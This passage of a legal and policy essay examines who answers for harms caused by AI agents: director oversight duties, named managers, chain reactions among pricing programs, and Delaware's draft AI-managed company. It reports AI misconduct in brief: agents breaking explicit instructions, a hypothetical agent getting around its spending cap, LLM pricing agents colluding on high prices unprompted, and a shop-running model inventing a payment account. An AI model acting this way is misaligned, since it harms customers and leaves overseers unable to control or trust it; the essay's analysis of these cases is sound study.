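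The phone chargers are a bigger risk for them. If the board had no way of hearing about dangerous products, the case would start to look like Blue Bell's. However, a shop with thousands of products could argue that no single hazard is as central to it as listeria is to an ice cream maker. Bonadurer's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* describes a 2025 ruling that let most of a similar claim proceed against a drug company's former directors and officers, who had allegedly failed to set up systems to oversee its compliance with federal drug rules.

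The retailer's board might instead have had a good system that the agent broke without anyone noticing. Suppose a compliance manager used to read suppliers' emails and send the directors a monthly list of safety warnings. When the agent took over the inbox, the lists got shorter, and the directors thought the products had become safer. They should have asked why the lists were shorter, but a court would probably treat this as a failed system rather than bad faith.

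It is easier to prove that directors ignored a warning if it appeared in the board's own papers. If a quarterly report mentions that the agent misfiled two recall notices and the directors order a fix, they have done enough, even if the fix fails. If the same line appears in four reports and nobody raises it, shareholders can reasonably argue that the directors chose to ignore it.

So never asking about the agent, however careless, is probably not a breach by itself. It becomes one if the agent handles something central to the company's safety or legal compliance and the directors made no other effort to learn about it. An online lender whose agent decides every application would be in a much worse position than the retailer, because lending law is as central to its business as food safety was to Blue Bell's.

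Under the older law, directors can assume that employees are honest until something suggests otherwise. They probably can't assume the same of an AI agent, because agents in published experiments have broken explicit instructions. The directors' best answer is that knowing that agents sometimes misbehave is different from being warned that their own agent has.

### Handing decisions to software

Boards delegate almost everything, so letting software set prices is not a breach of duty, but they can't delegate oversight. Armour and Eidenmüller conclude from *Marchand* that boards will increasingly have to consider questions such as what data the company's software uses, how it was trained and whether its goal matches the company's. The figures they cite suggest that few boards were organised for this: 3% of American public companies had a technology committee in 2013, and fewer than 7% had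 a compliance committee in 2017.

Hickman and Petrin (2021), in *Trustworthy AI and Corporate Governance*, ask whether companies need a chief AI officer or a dedicated board committee. They also think many boards will at first need extensive training or outside experts. A committee that doesn't understand the difference between a spending cap and a written instruction would find it easier to satisfy *Caremark* than to prevent another incident like the retailer's.

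German law is more specific about what a board must keep for itself. On the prevailing view, the management board may let software make decisions, but it must itself decide whether and how far the company uses AI. Its members need to understand what a system can and can't do, though not how the code works, and somebody must always be able to switch it off. They may not commit themselves in advance to following whatever the system recommends.

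Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. An AI agent is not an officer, employee or expert in this sense. If the retailer's agent writes the monthly report on its own performance, the directors could argue that the report is a company record, but they would be safer relying on a manager who has checked it.

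Software can't serve on a corporate board in Delaware or Germany. Section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation law requires directors to be natural persons, meaning human beings, and German law requires the same of both the management board and the supervisory board that monitors it. In 2014 a Hong Kong venture capital firm announced that it had put an algorithm called Vital on its board, but Armour and Eidenmüller note that Vital was legally only an observer.

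The main reason for requiring human directors is that a court can order a person to pay, and a regulator can ban one from the industry. The concepts of loyalty and bad faith are also hard to apply to a program that only optimises the goal it has been given. Armour and Eidenmüller think the purpose of the rule will change once software can run a company more cheaply than people can. The rule would then regulate the business, by ensuring that a human is responsible for oversight, and would no longer make it more efficient.

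The rule has gaps. Delaware lets a company's charter move the power to manage away from the board, and on one reading a charter could do without a board altogether. The Cayman Islands don't require any director to be human, while English law requires at least one. Requiring a human director guarantees that there is someone to sue, but it can't stop that director from signing whatever the agent produces without thinking about the decision.

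### When the judgment was a machine's

Under the business judgment rule, a court won't second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest, even if the decision turns out to be terrible. The rule exists because shareholders want directors to take risks, and because judges are poorly placed to say afterwards which risks were sensible.

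The rule protects directors' judgments, so it can cover their earlier decision to let the agent cancel orders at night, but not the 02:12 cancellation itself. If they discussed the danger of false reports and accepted it, a court will not second-guess that decision. If they never discussed it, there is no judgment to protect, and the shareholders can rely on the oversight duty instead. The shareholders must then prove bad faith, so a board that never thinks about its agent may be no worse off in practice than one that does.

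Sometimes the directors make the decision themselves, on the agent's advice. Suppose the agent recommends closing 30 shops and the board agrees after four minutes. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting in which they barely examined the price. To inform themselves about the shops, the retailer's directors needn't repeat the agent's calculations, but they should find out what data it used and what it left out, not only whether it is usually right.

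The rule can also protect directors when the company itself is at fault. For example, the service that would check every port closure against a second source costs $40,000 a year and would prevent about $144,000 of harm, so a retailer that does without it looks negligent. But if the retailer bears only $200,000 of each $900,000 loss, the service saves the company just $32,000 a year, which is less than its price, and the remaining $112,000 of the benefit goes to other people. Directors who reject the service after a proper discussion are probably protected, and could even say they were looking after their shareholders. The calculation changes if the retailer expects to pay for the harm to others, and directors may not knowingly break the law to save money. Armour and Eidenmüller argue that a duty framed only in terms of good faith gives directors little incentive to prevent harm to outsiders.

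German directors can be liable to their company for ordinary carelessness, and if the company sues, they have to prove that they took proper care. A German board with no record of why it let an agent cancel orders would therefore be in a weaker position than a Delaware board that also had no record.

### Britain's named managers

Delaware's courts look for bad faith among directors who may each have known very little, whereas British financial regulation requires firms to decide in advance who is responsible for what. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019, requires a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. Regulators must approve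 the most senior appointments.

A regulator can fine or ban a senior manager if it proves that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager didn't take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. It doesn't have to prove bad faith. It also doesn't have to show that an employee made the decision, so this test works well for automated responses.

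If the retailer were a bank, its chief operating officer would probably have to show what she did to oversee the agent. She might produce the test results, the limits she set and the questions she asked about false news reports. She would not have to show that nothing went wrong. A Delaware court would instead ask whether she had consciously ignored her duties, an accusation she could deny far more easily.

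The closest enforcement case concerns a computer system, though not one that chose its own responses. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new platform, and many customers couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB properly managed the supplier running the project, such as getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. A manager who accepts a developer's word that its agent is safe could face a similar finding.

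Regulators don't always pursue an individual. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, and software sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. The bank had no hard block to reject the whole order. In 2024 regulators imposed fines of £61.6 million, all on the company.

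The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers, has said it doesn't plan special rules for AI because existing ones, including this regime, already apply. That leaves managers unsure how much they must understand about a model nobody can fully explain. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the authority to publish guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance it expects from senior managers whose firms use AI.

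### A name for every automated response

Other companies could also name one accountable person for every automated response. In practice, they would have to name someone for each system rather than each response, since nobody can answer separately for 4,000 price changes. The retailer might record that its operations director answers for the purchasing agent.

Naming a manager responsible for each agent would do the most to solve the problem of many hands, in which everyone who worked on an agent may assume that somebody else has tested it. A manager who knows she is named has a strong reason to find out whether anyone has. Suppliers and regulators would also know whom to ask for an explanation. The company would need only a register and someone to keep it current.

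One objection is that the company will have appointed a scapegoat, or what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The operations director may have no say over the model, which a developer supplies, or the budget, which the finance director controls. If she asks for the second-source check and the finance director refuses, the register still lists only her name. A company could also give the job to somebody junior and treat the problem as solved.

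The British regime partly addresses this by naming senior people and judging them by what they could reasonably have done. A manager who asked for the check and was turned down has a good defence. But that protection depends on a regulator looking carefully at the facts. Inside an ordinary company, the person who decides whom to blame may be the same chief executive who refused to pay for the check.

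Naming a responsible person is therefore useful only if that person has some power. The operations director should not need anyone's approval to delay the launch, narrow the agent's permissions or switch it off. If a colleague overrules her, the register should record who did it and why, and that person should answer for the consequences. The duty in the McDonald's case to report warnings upwards works similarly, because once an officer has told the board about a danger, the directors can no longer claim they didn't know.

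Even with those powers, a named manager can't prevent every harm. If she tested the agent properly and it still got around its cap, she should have to explain what happened and fix it, but she doesn't deserve a penalty. Companies may find this hard to accept after a large overnight loss. If they punish her anyway, the next manager will either refuse the job or restrict the agent so tightly that it is no longer worth running.

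## When several companies' systems react to one another

A manager who answers for her own company's agent has no authority over other companies' software, but much of what her agent reacts to is produced by that software. Suppose the retailer raises its 4,000 prices at 02:12 and a rival's pricing software matches the increases at 02:20. The retailer's agent treats the rival's increases as further evidence that the port has closed and raises its prices again. Each company's response now triggers the other's. The original report about the port was false, but the price increases are real, so neither company would find an error by checking its data.

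### A $23 million book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each. Eisen followed the prices for more than a week and, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), explained how they had become so high.

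Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate the prices doubled about every three days. Eisen didn't see where they started, but from $50 it would have taken 55 rounds, or about eight weeks, to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed the problem, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97.

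Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath seems to have wanted to offer the cheapest new copy by a tiny margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so it charged enough to cover the cost and relied on its better ratings to attract buyers. If profnath had fixed its price by hand at $50, bordeebook's software would have set its price at $63.53 and left it there. The price could keep rising only because both sellers used software and their two multipliers had a product greater than 1.

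Neither seller could know the other's rule, but both could have known that they might be following another program. Repricing software was already spreading among Amazon's sellers in 2011, and *Institutional AI* (2026) cites later research that found it widespread there, which means much of the competition is between programs. A rule that copies a rival's price with no ceiling will also copy any mistake in that price.

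Both sellers were therefore careless, and either could have prevented the result alone. If profnath's program had capped its price at $500, bordeebook's price would have stopped at about $635. The case is unusually easy because both were at fault and either could have stopped it, and because nobody seems to have paid the inflated price.

### Thirteen minutes in May

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 involved far more companies, and it is much harder to identify one whose precautions would have prevented it. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the official report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets.

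At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The group was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the market's volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how fast the contracts were selling.

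The volume rule did not help to hide the fund's large order that afternoon. Such a rule normally works because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, firms whose software trades very quickly and holds little for long, first bought contracts from the fund, then began selling and passed many contracts back and forth among themselves. Each of those trades counted as volume, so the program sold faster.

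In an invented example of this feedback, each contract the fund sells leads to five trades within the minute, counting the sale itself. The fund's selling would then level off at about 1.8 times the rate that other people's ordinary trading would have produced. If each sale led to more than about 11 trades, 9% of the resulting volume would be more than the original sale, so the selling would keep accelerating, as the book prices did.

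The fall in E-mini prices spread to the stock market because other traders bought the cheap contracts and sold shares or S&P 500 funds at the same time. By 2:45:28 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buyers' remaining orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number they covered at the start of the day. According to CME Group, which owns the exchange, the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second.

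The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. It does this when automatic sell orders are about to trigger one another and push the price outside a preset range, which for the E-mini was six points either way. During the pause, traders could place and cancel orders, but no trades could go through. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

The pause covered only the E-mini, and some individual shares kept falling. Many small investors had stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a set level, and few buyers were left. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

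Knight Capital's router malfunctioned, but most of the software in the Flash Crash seems to have done what its owners set it up to do. Using records of every account that traded the E-mini, Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders traded the same way during the collapse as they had on the previous three days. They and the market's other short-term middlemen together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, so they were not going to absorb the sale of 75,000.

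Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". James Angel, a finance professor, told the Los Angeles Times (2010) that it was "a case of sloppy order execution". Both have a point. The fund could easily have given its program a minimum price or a maximum number of contracts per minute. But investors were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and the same program might have done little damage on a calmer day.

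The official report didn't name the fund, and officials avoided saying whether they might punish it. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that had added to the pressure on prices, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing (placing orders intending to cancel them). A small investor whose stop-loss order sold at a ruinous price would have had a weak negligence claim against the fund, because the fund had no relationship with the investor and had caused only financial loss. The practical remedy was for exchanges to cancel trades, and they cancelled some.

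### Headlines that were not true

The Flash Crash started with a real order, but a false report can set off the same kind of chain reaction. Only the first companies to react need to believe the report, because the others can react to what those companies do.

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell 143 points, or 1%, in two minutes, according to the Press Herald. The Trade, a trading magazine, reported that the index was back at its earlier level four minutes later. The fall took $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500, according to *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*. That figure overstates the harm, because only people who traded during those minutes lost money, and their losses went to the people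 they traded with.

Accounts differ on whether software or people sold first. In the Wall Street Journal article *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, Rogow (2013) blamed a program that searched news for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House". Programmers told him that a computer science graduate could write such a program in a day. But regulators had not identified any firm that ran the one he blamed.

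The market researcher Eric Hunsader pointed out that the first high-frequency traders didn't react until 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas most trading programs respond within milliseconds. Gandel (2013) reported in *Tweet Retreat* that Hunsader thought people had made the first trades and software had followed. The delay is better evidence than the programmers' guess, though it doesn't rule out a program that waited for other accounts to repeat the news. Trading firms keep their software secret, which is why *Hack Crash* calls it difficult to establish what caused what.

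On either account, other programs joined the selling because prices were falling. Prices had in fact fallen, so these programs could have checked every fact they used and still have sold. Firms that checked the tweet fared better. Rogow reports that some compared it with other news sources, the places people were tweeting from and movements in the wider market, and that their software automatically stopped trading when nothing confirmed it. This precaution was evidently available in 2013, so a firm that traded on the tweet without it looks careless.

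On 7 April 2025 a false headline sent market prices up. Donald Trump had just announced sweeping tariffs, and at about 8:30 that morning a television interviewer asked his economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, whether the president would consider pausing them for 90 days. Hassett said that the president would decide. Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025) reports that at about 10:11 an account on X with some 1,100 followers posted that Trump was considering a pause. Within about two minutes an account with more than 850,000 followers had repeated the claim, CNBC put it on screen, and Reuters published it based on CNBC's report.

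The S&P 500 jumped more than 7%, then lost nearly all of that gain after the White House denied the story, according to Fortune (2025). Michigan Public cites $2.4 trillion for the swings between 10:08 and 10:18. That period starts three minutes before the earliest post reporters found, so either the rumour was already spreading or some of the movement had another cause.

It isn't clear how much of the buying was automatic. People were involved in nearly every step that reporters could trace, from the posts to the cheering on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. Trading software probably followed the rising prices, as it had followed the falling ones in 2013. A program that required two news organisations to confirm the pause would also have failed, because Reuters was relying on CNBC.

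The stock market's emergency halts, known as circuit breakers, didn't help. Currency News' *The fake tariff rally*, an opinion piece, points out that the first one stops trading for 15 minutes when the whole market falls by 7% but does nothing when it rises. People who bought at the top lost money too, just as people do when they sell in a panic.

### High prices that nobody agreed on

Pricing programs can also react to one another in a way that keeps prices a little too high for years. This is harder to notice than a market crash or a $23 million book, and customers may never detect it.

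Economists call it tacit collusion when companies keep prices high without an agreement. Suppose two shops each earn $100 a week if both charge a high price and $60 if both charge a competitive one. A shop that undercuts the other earns $130 for one week, but then its rival responds and both earn $60 a week from then on. Undercutting gains the shop $30 once and costs it $40 in every later week. This is worthwhile only if the shop values a dollar of next week's profit at less than about 43 cents today, so all but very impatient shops keep their prices high.

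Software can make undercutting even less attractive. If the rival's program matches the cut within an hour instead of a week, the $30 gain shrinks to about 18 cents.

The idea that pricing algorithms might learn to collude by themselves dates from around 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026). It became a major subject of research after Calvano and colleagues published a simulation in 2020. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries out prices and keeps a running estimate of how much each one earns in the long run. They found that such programs can learn to charge more than the competitive price when they compete repeatedly, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). Nobody had designed the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

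Language models need less trial and error to learn a market because their training data includes textbooks on competition. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish and colleagues found that pricing agents built on these models reached high prices without instructions to collude. The wording of an agent's instructions affected how high prices went, but they stayed above the competitive level.

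*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether collusion between AI agents would survive when sellers differ. The agents used DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and could see their own prices, sales and profits but not how demand worked. The researchers told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to maximise it over a short one.

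| Sellers in the simulated market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
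| Two patient agents, one on a larger model than the other | 21% |

The patient agents often explained their prices as a way to avoid a destructive price war. Adding a fourth or fifth competitor weakened the effect, as did most differences between sellers, but a difference in model size barely changed it. The smaller model tended to follow the larger one's price.

These simulated markets are small, with no new competitors and no customer complaints. The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where Assad and colleagues (2024) studied the spread of pricing software. According to Keppo and colleagues' summary, margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted it. We would expect this if the programs had stopped undercutting each other. Better demand forecasting alone would explain it less well, because a station should benefit from better forecasts even when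 its neighbours still set prices by hand.

There is little comparable evidence yet on language models, which companies have only recently begun to use for pricing. Delta Air Lines has said that generative AI determines some of its domestic fares.

### Why competition law looks for an agreement

The managers of two petrol stations would be breaking the law if they met and agreed to charge 10 cents more, and in the United States they could go to prison. But their pricing programs may well be able to reach the same price by reacting to each other's prices without anyone breaking the law. Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law on price fixing, and California's equivalent, the Cartwright Act, prohibit agreements between two or more companies.

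There are good reasons for this. A shop has to consider its rivals' prices to run its business, and a court could hardly order it to ignore them. Judges would also find it hard to say what the price should have been. Requiring an agreement gives the court something to look for and gives companies a rule they can follow, which is not to discuss prices with competitors.

The rule worked reasonably well when companies found it hard to keep prices high without talking to one another, but software may make talking unnecessary. Keppo and colleagues quote a senior official at the US Department of Justice who warned of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". Some of these would not legally be cartels under the rule.

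The position is different if the agents communicate. Suppose the retailer's agent emails a rival's agent to suggest that neither discount sofas before Christmas, and the other agent accepts. Contract law already lets two companies' programs make a binding agreement that no person has read. A court could reasonably treat the emails as an agreement between the companies too, although a criminal charge that requires intent would probably be more difficult.

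### Landlords and a shared supplier

Competitors' use of the same pricing software falls between an explicit agreement and the use of separate programs that don't communicate. Each company deals only with the supplier, but the supplier can coordinate all of them.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to American landlords. The Department of Justice sued it in 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their rents and that RealPage used it to recommend prices to all of them. In the settlement, RealPage agreed to stop its software from using rivals' current private data to set rents. The settlement doesn't stop landlords from using pricing software.

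Keppo and colleagues regard their result on unequal data as experimental support for the government's theory, because prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level when one agent had less information about past prices. The support is rather indirect, since they restricted only one agent's data, whereas the settlement restricts the data for everyone who uses the software. The settlement would also do little about petrol stations and online shops, whose prices anyone can look up.

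California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to any "common pricing algorithm", defined as one that has at least two users and uses competitors' data. This includes data that is already public, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing anyone to adopt the prices it recommends. It covers every industry, while other states and cities have concentrated on rented housing (Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, *AB 325 and SB 763*).

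Lawyers disagree about how much California's amendments to the Cartwright Act change the law. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that they may not cover anything the Act didn't already cover, since a claimant still has to show a conspiracy or coercion. Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) describes liability for coercion as a significant addition. That liability could matter for a supplier that makes its customers justify every departure from the recommended price, because the claimant wouldn't have to prove that those customers had agreed with one another.

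The change in procedure may matter more than either prohibition. To start a case, a claimant now only has to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the complaint need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action by the companies. Customers can rarely know how a supplier's software works before a court orders the supplier to disclose it, so many earlier claims might have failed before anyone saw the evidence. Morgan Lewis notes that it is still unclear whether federal courts will apply the easier standard.

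AB 325 doesn't cover two companies that each build their own pricing software and never communicate. If two retailers separately build agents on the same general-purpose AI model, and each gives its agent the other's shelf prices, the model might count as a common pricing algorithm because it has two users and works with competitors' data. But without an agreement or coercion, the retailers still would not have violated AB 325.

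### Who should answer for a joint result

One approach is to hold each company responsible for its own part. This works for the book, since either seller could have prevented the problem by setting a price ceiling. It also works for the firms that traded on the AP tweet without checking it, if anyone can identify them. A company can't excuse a rule with no limits by pointing out that another company's rule had none either.

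Dividing the harm among the companies works less well when each acted reasonably, because it requires finding a fault in what each of them did, and there may be none. A high-frequency trader that refuses to buy an unlimited number of contracts in a falling market is being prudent, and more prudence from one trader would not have stopped the Flash Crash. The same problem arises with two petrol stations whose programs have each learned that price cuts are unprofitable. *Quoine v B2C2* involved only two companies, and even there the majority thought that both sides' programs had worked as designed.

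Another approach is to put the duty on whoever runs the marketplace or supplies the shared software. A seller sees only its rivals' prices, but Amazon could see both sellers' prices rising by 27% a day. A marketplace with 1,000 sellers has nearly 500,000 possible pairs of pricing rules, too many for the sellers to test, but the operator could cover them all with a single check for absurd prices. A shared supplier such as RealPage is in an even better position because it decides what data its software uses.

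The marketplace may have little reason to act, though. It often earns a commission on each sale, and a price that is 20% too high doesn't look absurd. If the law made marketplaces pay for every bad outcome, they would probably block many legitimate price changes. And petrol stations that compete along a road have no marketplace operator.

The last approach is to limit the damage with rules that don't assign blame. In the Flash Crash, a five-second pause helped more than any later finding of fault could have, and nobody had to work out the cause first. Such rules suit fast, visible failures that reverse once people have time to think. But whoever writes them has to anticipate the form the failure will take, and the circuit breakers of 2025 covered only a fall. People who lost money also don't get it back unless the exchange cancels the trades.

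Who should be held accountable seems to depend on who could most easily have stopped the chain of reactions. For the book, that was either seller. For the Flash Crash, it was mainly the exchanges, though the fund should still have set a minimum price. For rents, it is the software supplier. Where several parties could have acted, there is no reason to excuse any of them because the others also failed to.

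The remaining case is companies whose separate programs keep prices high without a shared supplier, marketplace or agreement. Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators reviewing a merger should ask whether it would make competitors' pricing goals more alike, since agents with different goals colluded less. They also found that instructions to avoid collusion affected how a second model, GPT-5-mini, set its prices. A regulator could require such instructions and test the software against copies of itself before companies use it. But a company's software could pass the test and still charge too much once rivals' programs had adapted to it, and customers would have nobody to recover the overcharge from.

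## Companies managed by an AI agent

Every company in the earlier examples had people in charge of it, even if they were asleep when its software acted. Several proposals would replace those people with an AI agent that decides what the company buys, sells and promises. All of the company's ordinary responses could then be automated, and there would be no board to explain why it had let software decide.

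### Early ideas

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that American law might already allow a company managed by an AI agent. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can arrange its management almost as they like. A founder sets up an LLC, writes internal rules that require it to do whatever a particular program decides, and then resigns as its only member. The company can still own property and sign contracts, but nobody owns it and only the program directs it. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, who wrote that anyone could "confer legal personhood on an autonomous computer algorithm" in this way.

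The founder's resignation is the main legal risk, because many state laws dissolve an LLC that goes several months without a member, and lawyers disagree about whether a company's own rules can override this. A founder who stays on as owner and never interferes gets almost the same result with less risk.

LoPucki called companies managed by an AI agent "algorithmic entities" and wanted the law to ban them. According to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), he thought they would mostly be useful for crime and worried that they would register wherever the rules were loosest.

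Armour and Eidenmüller expected software to take over first in what they call self-driving subsidiaries, which belong to an ordinary parent company and do one narrow job. The retailer could put its agent in charge of one. If a charger that the subsidiary sold burned down a flat and the subsidiary had only $50,000, the neighbour could normally recover no more than that from it, even if the parent had been collecting the profits for years. Armour and Eidenmüller propose combining strict liability with compulsory insurance. Under strict liability, a court would not have to decide whether a company with no people in it was careless, and the insurance would provide money to pay the victim. An insurer would also have a reason to examine the agent before covering it, although some insurers are now excluding AI altogether.

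### A shop run by Luna

An AI agent called Luna already does much of a manager's job at Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that Luna makes decisions about stock, prices and daily operations, hires employees and posts monthly updates on the shop's blog.

In an earlier and smaller experiment in 2025, Anthropic and the firm Andon Labs had a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Anthropic reported that the model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts and for a time told them to pay into an account it had made up. Models have improved a great deal since then, but creditors of a company run by an AI agent would still want to know how much the company can lose before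 it runs out of money.

Luna is not a legal person, so Andon Market's contracts and debts belong to whoever owns the business. A customer who slipped on a wet floor would sue that owner, as in any other shop. Delaware's proposal would change the legal position of both the agent and the owner.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

The Delaware House of Representatives draft bill discussed earlier would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AIC has an AI agent as its legal manager and exactly one owner, called its member. The owner chooses the agent and can replace it. If the AIC loses its agent, the owner must find a new one within 30 days and run the business in the meantime.

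To limit the risk that an AIC can't pay its debts, the draft requires it to be "adequately capitalized", which means passing five tests:

- It can stay in business.
- It has enough capital for the kind of business it does.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its assets exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount. Liabilities include contingent ones, which depend on a future event such as losing a lawsuit.
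- Its cash, together with investments it can quickly turn into cash, at least equals the same minimum.

Delaware's Secretary of State sets the minimum. The owner can't take profits out if the AIC would then fail a test.

The agent and the owner must each document every action they take in a signed record. If the retailer's agent had worked under this rule, investigators would have had a record of each of the 4,000 price changes. They might still not have known why the agent made them, because the draft doesn't require a record of its reasons. The owner must keep the AIC's business records for at least two years after its test ends.

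Before dealing with another party, an AIC must disclose who owns it, that the owner has a liability shield, that Delaware doesn't endorse the business, when the test will end and where to complain. Anyone who goes ahead after receiving these disclosures accepts that only Delaware's Court of Chancery can hear a dispute about the transaction.

Read literally, the draft would let an AIC sell to wholesalers but not to shoppers, so Andon Market couldn't become an AIC. An AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", which must be an "entity", and the definition of "entity" excludes individuals. The drafters may not have intended this, since the required disclosures refer to consumer protection complaints.

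AICs would exist only within a supervised trial lasting 30 months, with up to 24 months for each test. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice would decide which businesses to admit and which state rules to waive for them. Criminal law, consumer protection law and liability for damages would still apply. An applicant would have to show that it can shut its agent down. The trial's administrator could suspend a test immediately and order the AIC dissolved on reasonable grounds to believe that the owner had broken the law, was about to break it or was acting against the interests of Delaware's residents. The owner could appeal to the committee but not to a court.

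Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that agents will do business whether or not the law allows it. They expect that a ban would fail and that, without a lawful form, the activity would move offshore or onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. A company, they write, at least gives victims "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Both have a stake in the plan. Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing it, and Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State who would chair the committee.

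### A $3 million claim

How good a target the AIC would be for a lawsuit depends on two parts of the draft that are hard to reconcile. Suppose an AIC collects used batteries from shops and factories and pays contractors to recycle them. The minimum capital is $250,000, and the AIC has $400,000 in cash and no debts. Its agent arranges for damaged batteries to be stacked too close together. They catch fire and badly injure a man who lives next door. He has a valid claim for $3 million.

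Under section 81-303, the AIC's debts are its alone, and the owner doesn't have to pay them merely because it is the owner. If the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time, the neighbour also can't sue the owner solely because the AIC was the owner's instrument or agent. If this were the only relevant section, the neighbour would get $400,000 and the owner would lose only what it had invested.

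But section 81-402 requires the owner to add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce that duty on the AIC's behalf. Once the claim counts as a $3 million liability, the AIC needs assets of more than:

$3,000,000 + $250,000 = $3,250,000

The AIC has $400,000, so the owner has to add just over $2,850,000. The neighbour can then collect his whole claim from the AIC. On this reading the owner pays for everything, and the shield only means the money passes through the AIC first.

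The owner's lawyers would point out that section 81-303 rules out liability "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". They would say that nobody creates a shield in one section to remove it in another, and that the duty to add capital must be about ordinary working funds. The neighbour's lawyers would reply that the owner owes this money to the AIC under a separate section, and that the capital tests expressly count contingent liabilities. The neighbour seems to have the better argument on the wording. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also describe failing to capitalise the company as an exception to the shield, but they don't explain how far the exception goes.

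Even if the neighbour is right about the duty, the draft gives no method for valuing a claim before a court has decided it. If the neighbour has a 40% chance of winning, his claim might count as $1.2 million, in which case the owner would have to add just over $1,050,000, or it might count as nothing until he wins.

The owner can dissolve the AIC at any time, even right after the fire. The neighbour could then recover from the AIC's remaining assets and from whatever the owner received in the winding-up. Under the draft, the duty to add capital clearly survives if the owner dissolves, but it is unclear whether it survives if the AIC does.

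The owner may not have $2,850,000 either. In the trial, the owner must be a Delaware company or similar organisation, whose own shareholders normally have limited liability too. When it applies, it must prove that it has adequate capital, but the draft doesn't expressly require it to maintain adequate capital afterwards.

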